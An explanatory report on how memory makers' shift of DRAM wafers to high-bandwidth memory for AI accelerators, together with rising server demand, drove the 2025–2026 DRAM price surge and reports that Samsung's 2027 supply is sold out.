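# Memory Makers' Shift to High-Bandwidth Memory and Samsung's Sold-Out 2027 DRAM Supply

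## What DRAM and high-bandwidth memory are and how they are sold

In November 2026 the Korean press reported that Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, had promised customers nearly all the DRAM it would make in 2027. Outlets abroad soon repeated the story, including One Percent Lows, whose *Samsung memory production capacity reportedly booked through 2029* (2026) carried the label "unconfirmed report". The reports attributed the sell-out partly to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM for AI processors that makers had been producing in place of ordinary memory.

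### The kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers, phones and servers. It holds the programs and data that a processor is using. Each bit is stored in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor, and a charge in the capacitor stands for a one. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. The contents are lost when the power goes off.

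All DRAM works this way, and the products differ mainly in how they connect to the processor. DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, comes as a row of chips on a plug-in module with 64 data lines (the server version is called an RDIMM). LPDDR runs at a lower voltage to save battery, and phone makers solder it close to the processor. GDDR, used in graphics cards and game consoles, sends data several times faster down each line but uses more power. The industry calls these conventional DRAM, a term that covers everything except HBM.

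To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds DRAM chips thin, stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of them and runs vertical wires through the stack. The stack sits a few millimetres from the processor on a slab of silicon, which can carry far finer wiring than a circuit board. HBM is faster because it has more connections. A stack of HBM4, the generation Samsung began shipping in volume in February 2026, has 2,048 data lines. Each runs at roughly the speed of a DDR5 line, so one stack delivers about 2 terabytes a second, compared with about 50 gigabytes a second for a fast DDR5 module.

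NAND flash is used for storage rather than working memory, in devices such as phones and solid-state drives (SSDs). Its cells trap charge behind an insulator and hold it for years without power. Reading from NAND takes roughly a thousand times longer than reading from DRAM.

An AI accelerator, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), needs HBM because it can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply data. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the accelerator has to read through the model's parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, a single DDR5 module would need about two seconds to deliver all 100 gigabytes. Twelve modules in parallel, a common arrangement in servers, would need about 0.17 seconds, and eight stacks of HBM4 about 0.006 seconds. Memory speed still limits much of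 the work, even though operators can answer many users in one pass through the parameters and many newer models read only some of their parameters for each token.

AI buyers need conventional DRAM as well as HBM, which matters for understanding the shortage. Their servers contain ordinary processors (CPUs), which use DDR5 or LPDDR. The CPUs prepare data, run the tools that AI agents call on and assign work to the accelerators, and their number has grown as agents have spread. The market-research firm Counterpoint found that cloud AI systems had gone from four GPUs per CPU to two and were heading for one, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* also describes a move toward equal numbers of GPUs and CPUs. The memory per CPU has grown too. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has 1.5 terabytes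 of conventional DRAM, close to three times as much as in the previous generation. That adds up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR in the 72-GPU rack that Nvidia announced, compared with about 21 terabytes of HBM.

### Wafers, dies and yield

A memory factory, or fab, starts with wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. It builds hundreds of identical chips on each disc and then cuts them apart into dies. Some dies fail, and the share that work is the yield. The industry counts its output in bits, since a new die may hold twice as much as an old one:

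bit output = wafers × dies per wafer × bits per die × yield

If a wafer carries 1,000 dies of 2 gigabytes each and 90% of them work, it provides 1,800 gigabytes. HBM also has a second yield, for stacking, because one bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers is added successfully 98% of the time, only about 78% of the stacks work.

A memory maker can produce more bits by processing more wafers, which takes clean-room space and machines, or by shrinking the cells so that each wafer holds more, but neither can be done quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, industry revenue was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while Counterpoint put the growth in bits shipped at only about 4%, 凤凰网 reported, so almost all the added revenue came from higher prices. The average price that quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte.

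HBM is made on the same production lines as the standard DRAM in servers and PCs, according to *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, an analysis for S&P Global by Jishnu and Ansari (2026). A wafer used for HBM can't be used for standard DRAM, and a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* reports that the research firm TrendForce expected HBM to use 22% of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 and to supply 9% of DRAM bits.

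NAND mostly doesn't compete with DRAM for production lines. Manufacturers build hundreds of layers of NAND cells into a single die and etch deep holes through them, which takes different machines, so they can't switch a running line from NAND to DRAM between batches. A company can clear a NAND hall and refit it for DRAM, and the two products compete for the same investment budget, but these shifts happen over quarters and years.

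But the price of NAND per bit also rose, by about 16% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint data in 권 (2026), *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*, on the Korean news site iNews24. Part of the increase came from a shift toward expensive drives for data centers. HBM can hardly have caused the rest by taking wafers from NAND, which suggests that demand from data centers would have raised memory prices somewhat even if HBM used no more silicon than DDR5.

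### Who makes it

Three companies make most of the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of a market worth $192.6 billion, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of the remainder belongs to CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) of China, which has 9% according to Counterpoint. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, all Taiwanese, are much smaller. They make older types of DRAM that the big three are moving away from. Selling these is currently good business, and Nanya's revenue rose 59.9% in one quarter.

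The latest full set of HBM shares is a quarter older and comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The table shows revenue shares for HBM alongside Counterpoint's for all DRAM. Its third-quarter column comes from 凤凰网.

| Maker | All DRAM, Q2 2025 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 39% | 29% | 64% | 50% |
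| Micron | 22% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | 4% | 9% | – | – |

SK hynix led the whole DRAM market in mid-2025 because of its HBM sales. It then lost market share as prices rose faster for conventional DRAM, which Samsung sells more of.

Whether SK hynix still leads in HBM is uncertain. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung passed it in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based this on export statistics for the Korean provinces where the two companies make and package HBM. Its growth rates imply that the companies were almost level in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, but Counterpoint put SK hynix about 50% ahead of Samsung in that quarter. Because Bernstein's and Counterpoint's measurements already differed before Samsung might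 have overtaken SK hynix, it seems safer to say that Samsung has caught up a good deal than that it leads.

Based on Bernstein's numbers and TrendForce's totals, HBM brought in only about an eighth of Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter and about a seventh of SK hynix's, and conventional DRAM brought in the rest.

### Contracts, spot sales and the cycle

Large buyers such as PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies negotiate a contract price with the manufacturers, traditionally once a quarter. Smaller buyers, module assemblers and traders deal in chips for immediate delivery at the spot price. The spot market handles a small part of the volume, but analysts watch it closely because its prices move daily and often change direction before contract prices do. Each generation of HBM has to pass a customer's tests with a particular accelerator, and the makers have usually settled HBM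 volumes and prices with a handful of buyers about a year ahead.

A long-term agreement (LTA) commits the buyer and seller for several years, often with money paid up front. Many current LTAs leave the price to periodic negotiation but cap it, and TrendForce estimates that such caps cover nearly half of the volume customers buy. According to Evertiq, this is one reason TrendForce expects conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by only 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Buyers with LTAs can also order outside them. North American cloud companies ordered more server modules after closing their multi-year deals, and those extra orders were the main cause of the third quarter's rise in contract prices.

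Buyers had little reason to make such commitments in the past, because a glut usually followed a shortage. DDR5 chips from different makers meet the same standard, so customers can choose on price. Most of a fab's cost comes before it produces its first wafer, so in a slump a maker is better off running the line at any price that covers materials and power. When prices are high, the makers all order capacity at about the same time, but a new fab takes two years or more to build and equip, so the capacity arrives together, perhaps after demand has fallen. Customers widen the swings by ordering more than they need in a shortage and using up their stocks in a glut.

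Turns in the memory market are hard to predict. In November 2018 the industry's statistics body, WSTS, forecast that memory revenue would fall by 0.3% in 2019, but it fell by 32.6%, according to Silicon Almanac. Another slump in 2022 and 2023 pushed all three large makers into losses. By the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix's operating margin was 80%.

Long-term agreements might dampen this cycle, as TechInsights suggests, because a maker with five years of orders can build a fab at less risk and a buyer with guaranteed supply has less reason to hoard. The prepayments make the commitments somewhat more credible. Micron's long-dated contract liabilities, which are roughly customer prepayments for deliveries more than a year away, rose from $142 million in August 2025 to $12.9 billion in September 2026. But no agreement of this kind has yet gone through a slump, when customers would want to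 get out. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of possible overcapacity after the present shortage.

### What "sold out" can mean

A memory maker is sold out for a year when it has promised all of that year's planned output to customers, but people in the industry use the phrase for promises that vary widely in how binding they are.

"Sold out" may mean that signed contracts bind both sides to set quantities. In October 2026 the Korean broker KB Securities estimated that five-year agreements covered 70% of the conventional DRAM and NAND that Samsung planned to make in 2027, and that separate commitments covered all of its HBM. Together these made up about 80% of Samsung's planned memory output. EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026) reported the estimate. By that estimate, Samsung's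 conventional memory was well short of sold out a month before the November reports.

"Sold out" may also mean that maker and buyer have agreed on quantities but not yet on the price, or perhaps even signed a contract. Citing unnamed industry sources, Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, wrote in August that manufacturers had completed much of their allocation talks for the following year, which is a weaker claim than the headline's.

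In the loosest sense, "sold out" means that a maker treats its output as sold because it expects more demand than it can meet. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, Samsung said on its October 29 earnings call that it had signed long-term agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. Someone who treats those ten pending agreements as signed will call the supply sold out sooner.

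On its July earnings call, Samsung described only its HBM as "sold out" for 2027, with price negotiations complete. For memory as a whole, it plans to commit 60–70% of capacity to binding multi-year agreements, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung*, a report on the call. That would leave 30–40% to be sold on shorter terms. A claim that all of Samsung's conventional DRAM for 2027 is sold must therefore rest partly on allocations or expected orders, unless the company has committed more than it said it intended to.

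## 2023 to 2025: Why moving wafers to HBM reduces the supply of other memory

### How the makers converted their lines

Orders for AI accelerators jumped in 2023, and each new model needed more HBM than the last. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia's H100 had 80 gigabytes and its successor in the GB200 system had 192. The memory makers were still in a slump and were reluctant to build new fabs, so they got much of the extra HBM by converting lines that made conventional DRAM.

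A line converted to HBM keeps most of its machines. The maker adds tools that form through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical wires that connect the dies in a stack, and tools that put tiny solder bumps on both faces of the wafer. Delivering and testing this equipment takes 9 to 12 months, according to TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (2023), while a new fab takes two years or more. TSV tools are the main bottleneck in a conversion, and analysts now usually measure HBM capacity by how many wafers a maker can put through the TSV steps each month.

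In August 2023, TrendForce expected the industry's HBM output, in bits, to rise by 105% in 2024. Seven months later, the forecast had risen to 260% (Wu, 2024, *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*). Wu expected memory makers to have TSV capacity for about 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, or 14% of all DRAM capacity. Samsung planned about 130,000 and SK hynix 120,000. Asiae's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported that TrendForce put Micron, which had little experience with TSVs, at only 20,000.

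Memory makers had a financial reason to convert wafers to HBM. A gigabyte of HBM sold for about five times the price of a gigabyte of DDR5 in 2024, according to TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024). If a gigabyte of HBM took three times the wafer area, a wafer of HBM brought in about two thirds more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. Packaging costs offset some of that extra revenue, but Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) reported that HBM margins were above the company's average. Samsung probably gained less, because its HBM yields were worse than its rivals'.

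The table shows TrendForce's estimates of how much of the industry's DRAM production went to HBM. The estimates for 2023 and 2024 date from spring 2024, and the later ones come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (June 2026).

| | HBM share of DRAM wafers at year-end | HBM share of DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 2% |
| 2024 | 14% | 5% |
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
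| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% |

Kim Taewoo, an executive vice president at Samsung, similarly said in September 2026 that HBM would take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity in 2027, up from about 20%, and that this could limit the supply of conventional DRAM. 金融界's Chinese report *三星高管预计HBM明年将占DRAM全球产能近三成* (2026) relayed his remarks from Reuters.

In 2024 TrendForce expected HBM to pass 10% of DRAM bits in 2025, but it later estimated 8%. Low yields may be part of the reason. Makers were then moving from eight dies per stack to twelve, and TrendForce wrote in *Manufacturing of HBM3e 12hi Products Requires Overcoming Learning Curve for Yield Rate* (2024) that it was uncertain how much of the new capacity would produce usable HBM.

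The conversion affected the newest conventional memory most. DRAM makers call their recent process generations 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma, and each packs cells more tightly than the one before. TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) forecast that by the end of 2024 these advanced processes would account for about 40% of all DRAM wafers, and that HBM would use 35% of those advanced wafers. That is about 14% of all DRAM wafers, the same as Wu's estimate, but buyers of the latest DDR5 or LPDDR were competing with HBM for the advanced wafers, where its forecast share was much higher.

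In the same release, TrendForce (2024) warned that prioritizing HBM could cause a DRAM shortage if the makers didn't add enough advanced capacity, and noted that their 2023 losses had made them cautious about adding it. Micron expected to end its 2024 fiscal year with over 10% less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak. HBM was therefore taking a growing share of total wafer capacity, which had shrunk at Micron at least.

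### What a stack costs in silicon

Micron's HBM3E stack for Nvidia's B300 has twelve 3-gigabyte DRAM dies on top of a base die, according to TechInsights' teardown, *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*. Making those 36 gigabytes takes far more wafer area than making twelve DDR5 dies of the same capacity, and several steps of the process contribute to the difference.

Much of the reduction in supply comes from HBM's larger dies. According to Wu, an HBM die is 35–45% larger than a DDR5 die made on the same process with the same capacity. Patel and colleagues report a wider gap between two SK hynix products. The company's DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 stores 0.16, so the HBM3 needs 85% more area per bit.

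An HBM die is larger because it has to deliver data much faster. DRAM designers divide the cells into banks, which are blocks that can work at the same time, and each bank needs its own circuits to select a row of cells and amplify their faint charges. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die. Running so many banks in parallel also requires wide data paths and a heavy power supply. An HBM3E die can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). The TSVs take up more area too.

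Larger dies also fail more often, since each has more area in which a defect can fall. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a paper on chip costs, uses a standard formula for this:

die yield = (1 + DS/c)^(−c)

Here D is the number of defects per unit area, S is the die's area and c describes how much the defects cluster. Suppose there are 0.2 defects per square centimetre and c is 3. A die of 70 square millimetres then has a yield of about 87%, and one 40% larger about 83%. DRAM makers can repair many defects by switching in spare rows and columns of cells, so actual yields differ, but the larger die still has a lower yield.

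Manufacturers make TSVs by etching holes into the silicon and filling them with metal. Every DRAM die except the top one needs them. They carry power as well as data, and if too little power reaches the upper dies, the stack fails or runs too slowly. SK hynix put nearly six times as many TSVs in its HBM3E as before, which reduced the voltage lost on the way up by as much as 75%. Patel and colleagues think makers lose more HBM in processing the wafers than in stacking the dies. TrendForce put the yield of the TSV process for HBM3E at only 40–60% in 2024, according to DiskMFR's trade blog post *TrendForce* (2024).

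The manufacturer then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away the back until the ends of the TSVs show. A wafer starts out 775 micrometres thick, and the finished dies are 30–50 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025). Silicon this thin warps and cracks easily. Taller stacks need even thinner dies, because the industry standard allows an HBM4 stack 775 micrometres of height whether it has 12 DRAM dies or 16. That leaves an average of 60 micrometres per layer in a 12-die stack and 46 in a 16-die stack, counting the base die and the gaps between dies.

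Makers test the dies before stacking, since they can't replace a bad one afterwards. Micron HBM designer Raghu Sreeramaneni pointed out that one unreliable DRAM die makes the whole processor package unreliable (Fireside Alpha, *Hot Chips '26*, 2026). But stricter limits on errors mean that fewer dies pass. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) models this with the probability p that a die's error rate is below a set limit. The cost per gigabyte is the price of a wafer divided by the gigabytes on the dies that pass, so it is proportional to 1/p. If a stricter limit lowers p from 90% to 80%, cost and wafer area per gigabyte both rise by 12.5%. The paper proposes correcting more errors in the processor's memory controller, which would let makers use dies they now reject.

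The manufacturer then stacks the dies that pass. The TSVs are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres or less. Samsung and Micron press and heat the layers one at a time. SK hynix melts all the joints together and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which is faster and carries heat away better. With a chance y of success per layer, a stack of n dies works with probability y^n:

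| Success per layer | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

A failed stack also wastes the good dies in it. At a 99% yield per layer, a maker uses about 13.5 tested dies for each working 12-die stack and 18.8 for each working 16-die stack. Actual yields probably fall faster with height than the formula implies, because small faults add up. Patel and colleagues note that a slight tilt, harmless in a few layers, can put the top of a taller stack too far out of line.

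The base die sits under the DRAM dies and passes data between the stack and the processor. Memory makers used to produce it on their own DRAM lines. For HBM4, Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process for logic chips, and SK hynix has turned to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. This relieves the DRAM lines only slightly, since the base is one die in thirteen or seventeen, and it uses other scarce capacity. HBM4 base dies took an estimated 50–60% of Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity in August 2026, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026).

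According to Wu, HBM takes 1.5 to 2 months longer to make than DDR5, and more than half a year in total from starting the wafer to finishing the package. When a maker converts a line from DDR5 to HBM, buyers therefore lose the DDR5 well before the replacement HBM is ready.

### Micron's ratio and why it is growing

The trade ratio combines these losses. It is the number of gigabytes of DDR5 that a maker could have produced from the wafers it used for one gigabyte of HBM. Sreeramaneni put it at about three for HBM3E in a talk on August 23, 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. The figure covers die design, packaging and the more complicated manufacturing, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Asked whether newer generations were narrowing the gap, Sreeramaneni said it was "definitely not getting better" and that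 Micron could close it only by giving up performance.

Micron also showed that an accelerator package with two GPUs and eight 12-die stacks of HBM4 contains more than 12,000 square millimetres of silicon, about 90% of which is memory. That memory would cover about 15% of a 300-millimetre wafer, before any losses.

Wu's figures imply a lower ratio than Micron's three. If an HBM die is 35–45% larger than its DDR5 counterpart and its yield, including packaging, is 20–30% lower, the ratio is between 1.7 and 2.1. With the 85% area gap that Patel and colleagues found at SK hynix and a yield 30% lower, it is about 2.6. Wu was writing in March 2024, when most HBM was of an older generation with shorter stacks, which may explain some of the difference. Micron also has an interest in telling investors and customers that memory will stay scarce. But it has given the same figure for HBM3E since June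 2024, and TrendForce's estimates of wafers and bits fit a ratio a little under three.

Micron executive Sumit Sadana said in August 2026 that the ratio would rise to approach four by HBM4E, the generation due in volume in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). TrendForce gave a range of three to four at a Seoul event in November, according to Sean's *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (2026).

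HBM4 needs more silicon per bit than HBM3E, mainly because it doubles the number of data lines from 1,024 to 2,048. Each die has twice as many banks, and the extra circuits, wiring and TSVs make it larger without storing more data. Higher speeds on each line add to the power the die has to distribute. As makers stack sixteen dies instead of twelve, they lose more stacks to bonding faults and more dies to thinning.

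Samsung expects the same for HBM4E and for HBM5, the generation after it. On its October 2026 earnings call, the company said both would have larger chips and more metal wiring steps, which would limit supply, 권 reported. The extra wiring steps keep each wafer on the machines longer, so a fab of a given size finishes fewer wafers, and a ratio that counts only wafers does not include that reduction.

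Micron's ratio also applies only when both products use the same process generation. Micron makes its HBM4 on 1-beta, while its newest conventional DRAM uses 1-gamma, which fits 30% more bits into the same area, according to StatementDog's *美光科技 (MU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Micron's June 2025 earnings call. When HBM on 1-beta is compared with DDR5 on 1-gamma, a ratio of three becomes 3.9. The process difference should disappear with HBM4E, which Micron plans to make on 1-gamma.

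### The arithmetic of moving wafers

Suppose the industry processes W wafers and gives a share h of them to HBM. If one wafer of DDR5 counts as one unit of memory and the trade ratio is r, then

conventional output = W(1 − h)

HBM output = Wh/r

The table shows the results for 100 wafers.

| Share given to HBM | Trade ratio | Conventional output | HBM output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
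| 20% | 3 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 30% | 3 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 30% | 4 | 70 | 7.5 | 77.5 |

Raising HBM's share of wafers from 20% to 30% at a ratio of three removes 10 units of conventional memory and adds only 3.3 units of HBM. If the ratio also rises to four, the ten extra wafers add less than one unit of HBM, because all of the HBM then takes more silicon. The actual change in 2027 should be milder, since HBM4E will be only part of the year's output.

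The formula agrees quite well with TrendForce's estimates. With a ratio of three, HBM wafer shares of 14%, 18%, 22% and 30% would give HBM 5.1%, 6.8%, 8.6% and 12.5% of all bits, and TrendForce estimates 5%, 8%, 9% and 13%. It makes sense that most of the estimates are slightly higher, because they compare HBM with all other DRAM, including older types with fewer bits per wafer, while Micron's ratio compares HBM with DDR5 on the same process.

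When HBM's share of capacity rises from 20% to 30%, ten of every 100 wafers move from conventional DRAM to HBM. Conventional output falls from 80 wafers' worth to 70, or by 12.5%, whatever the trade ratio. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026) argues that the squeeze on conventional DRAM may be two to three times the change in HBM's share, which seems to count the ratio twice. The ratio determines how much HBM those ten wafers produce. It would affect the loss of DDR5 only if the makers had promised a fixed quantity of HBM, since each further gigabyte would then displace three or four gigabytes of DDR5.

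According to Korean industry estimates, Samsung will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from about 180,000 a month in 2026 to about 250,000 in 2027. If the extra 70,000 wafers all came from conventional DRAM, Samsung would lose 70,000 wafers' worth of DDR5 a month and gain only as much memory, in the form of HBM, as about 23,000 DDR5 wafers would provide.

### When conventional output can still grow

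These examples hold the number of wafers and the bits on each wafer constant, but both can increase. If HBM's share goes from 20% to 30%, total capacity, measured in bits of DDR5, must grow by about 14% to keep conventional output level. Makers could achieve that with 7% more wafers and 7% more bits per wafer.

That much growth within a year isn't easy. DRAM density now takes about ten years to double, according to *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), which works out at 7% a year. Converting old lines can bring larger gains for a while. Samsung, for instance, planned in 2024 to move its Line 15 from an older process to 1-beta or newer. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (June 2026) reported that manufacturers were moving aggressively to advanced processes and that this had raised expectations for bit growth, even though HBM was still limiting conventional capacity. New plants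 will also add wafers, but mostly not for some years.

Conventional DRAM output probably kept growing from 2023 to 2025. Micron expected demand for DRAM bits to rise by a mid-teens percentage in 2024. If the industry's total output grew by 15% a year for two years while HBM went from 2% to 8% of bits, total output rose by 32% and conventional output by 24%. On those assumptions, the shift to HBM slowed the growth of conventional memory but did not reverse it. If the makers had used HBM's 18% of wafers for conventional DRAM at the end of 2025, they would have produced about 22% more of it.

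Memory makers can also reverse the shift to HBM. A converted line can still make DDR5 if the maker skips the TSV steps, and Samsung and SK hynix reportedly directed some flexible capacity to server DDR5 in mid-2026, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*.

Memory makers moved a modest share of their wafers to HBM in any one year. HBM's share rose from about 14% to 18% during 2025, which by itself would have cut conventional output by less than 5%. Buyers can't easily reduce their memory use at short notice, so even a small shortfall can raise prices a lot. Still, a shift of this size probably doesn't fully explain the steep rise in conventional DRAM prices from the autumn of 2025.

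## Autumn 2025 to summer 2026: Conventional DRAM runs short and becomes as profitable as HBM

### How fast prices rose

TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (September 24, 2025) forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. On October 29, TrendForce raised the forecast to 18–23% because cloud companies were ordering more server memory. It later reported that prices had risen 45–50% that quarter.

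Samsung reportedly raised the price of a 32GB DDR5 module by 60%, from $149 in September to $239 in November. These figures come from Chippong's *Samsung Lifts DDR5 Contract Prices Up to 60%* (2026), a trade blog post that gives no source for them, but they are in line with TrendForce's average for the quarter. Prices reportedly rose about 50% for 16GB and 128GB modules, to $135 and $1,194, and over 30% for 64GB and 96GB modules.

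SK hynix told investors on its third-quarter earnings call that its 2026 capacity for HBM, DRAM and NAND was "essentially sold out", according to Chippong. In December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory modules and drives to consumers under its Crucial brand. It kept its customers in data centers, cars, industry, defence and telecoms. PC builders lost one of the few retail brands owned by a memory maker, but the exit didn't by itself reduce the supply of DRAM, since Micron could sell the same dies to other customers.

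Even Samsung's own phone division had trouble getting memory. According to Sohail's *Samsung Has Reportedly Rejected A DRAM Supply Request*, which cites the Korean newspaper Sedaily, the phone division asked the chip division for a supply contract of more than a year, but the chip division refused and offered to renegotiate every three months. After senior executives stepped in, the phone division still secured supply only until the end of 2025. By then, the price of 12 GB of LPDDR5X had risen from $33 at the start of the year to $70.

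The report relies on unnamed industry sources, but the chip division had a good reason to refuse. TrendForce expected LPDDR5X prices to rise by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, which would have raised the price of that $70 part to about $133, so selling at November's price for a year would have cost the division a lot of revenue. Samsung treated outside customers the same way for a time. PC Gamer reported that Samsung said in early 2026 that it didn't want to commit volumes to particular customers while prices were rising quickly, and that it could fill only 70% of DRAM orders.

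Conventional DRAM contract prices rose most in the first quarter of 2026, by 93–98% from the previous quarter, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). In February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) had raised the forecast from 55–60% to 90–95%. It predicted that PC memory prices would at least double and that all the main product types would have their steepest quarterly rise on record. The table shows how TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM contract prices changed and what happened, with all figures given as changes from the previous quarter.

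| Quarter | Forecasts | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | – |

TrendForce published the second-quarter forecast in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and repeated it in June. If the forecasts for the second and third quarters were right, conventional DRAM cost between 5.0 and 5.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. That is consistent with industry revenue rising nearly fivefold while shipments stayed almost flat, because revenue also includes HBM, whose price rose much less.

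Price increases slowed in the third quarter because PC and phone makers had reached the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Several American cloud companies had also signed multi-year agreements that restricted further increases, as TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) explains. However, Simon Chen, chairman of the module maker Adata, said in July that manufacturers had told customers to expect prices to rise another 20–30%, according to TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026).

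By then Samsung had already told investors on its April 30 earnings call that the gap between supply and demand would be more severe in 2027 than in 2026, Seok reported for the Korean site Digital Today. Its fulfilment rate, the share of customers' demand that it could meet, was at a record low. Customers who feared a shortage were also ordering early for 2027, which Samsung said they hadn't done in past years. These statements are useful evidence because they come from the company itself, though a forecast of scarcity also helps a seller in price talks.

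### Why conventional DRAM ran short

TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to HBM, whose large dies displaced conventional DRAM as cloud companies built AI data centers. There is good evidence that this displacement contributed. In September 2025 TrendForce reported that the three large makers were giving their advanced capacity mainly to HBM and high-end server DRAM, which left less for PCs, phones and consumer devices.

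Most of the new capacity was for HBM too. TrendForce (2025), citing the Taiwanese press, reported that SK hynix's M15X fab, due for completion in late 2025, was mainly for HBM. Micron was turning one of its Taiwanese plants into a packaging line, and its new fab in Boise would not begin mass production until 2027. So the makers had moved existing wafer capacity away from conventional memory and planned little new supply of it.

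But the shift to HBM doesn't fully explain the shortage. The makers were converting lines to HBM throughout 2024 and early 2025, yet contract prices for conventional DRAM were falling in the first quarter of 2025. Something else must have changed between then and the autumn.

The main change was probably higher demand for server memory. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) dates this change to the third quarter of 2025, when companies installed more AI servers than expected and the large cloud providers began buying DDR5 for 2026 and 2027. In October, TrendForce expected global server shipments to grow by only about 4% in 2026, so most of the extra demand had to come from more memory per server.

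TrendForce reported in June 2026 that cloud companies were moving from training language models to running them for users, which required many general-purpose servers. These servers use RDIMMs, the server version of DDR5 modules, instead of HBM, and cloud companies began buying RDIMMs in a wider range of sizes. The spread of AI agents added to this demand.

The makers couldn't respond quickly because they had invested little after the 2023 slump. In January 2024 SK hynix was still holding back production of older memory and planned to stay cautious until stocks returned to normal, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Legacy-Centered Production Cuts*. Late that year Samsung told analysts that it was reducing its output of conventional DRAM and NAND because demand was falling. KED Global's *SK Hynix, Samsung to cut legacy DRAM output* attributes the low prices then to growing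 volumes from Chinese makers. So a year before the shortage, the Korean companies had reasons largely unrelated to HBM for making less conventional DRAM.

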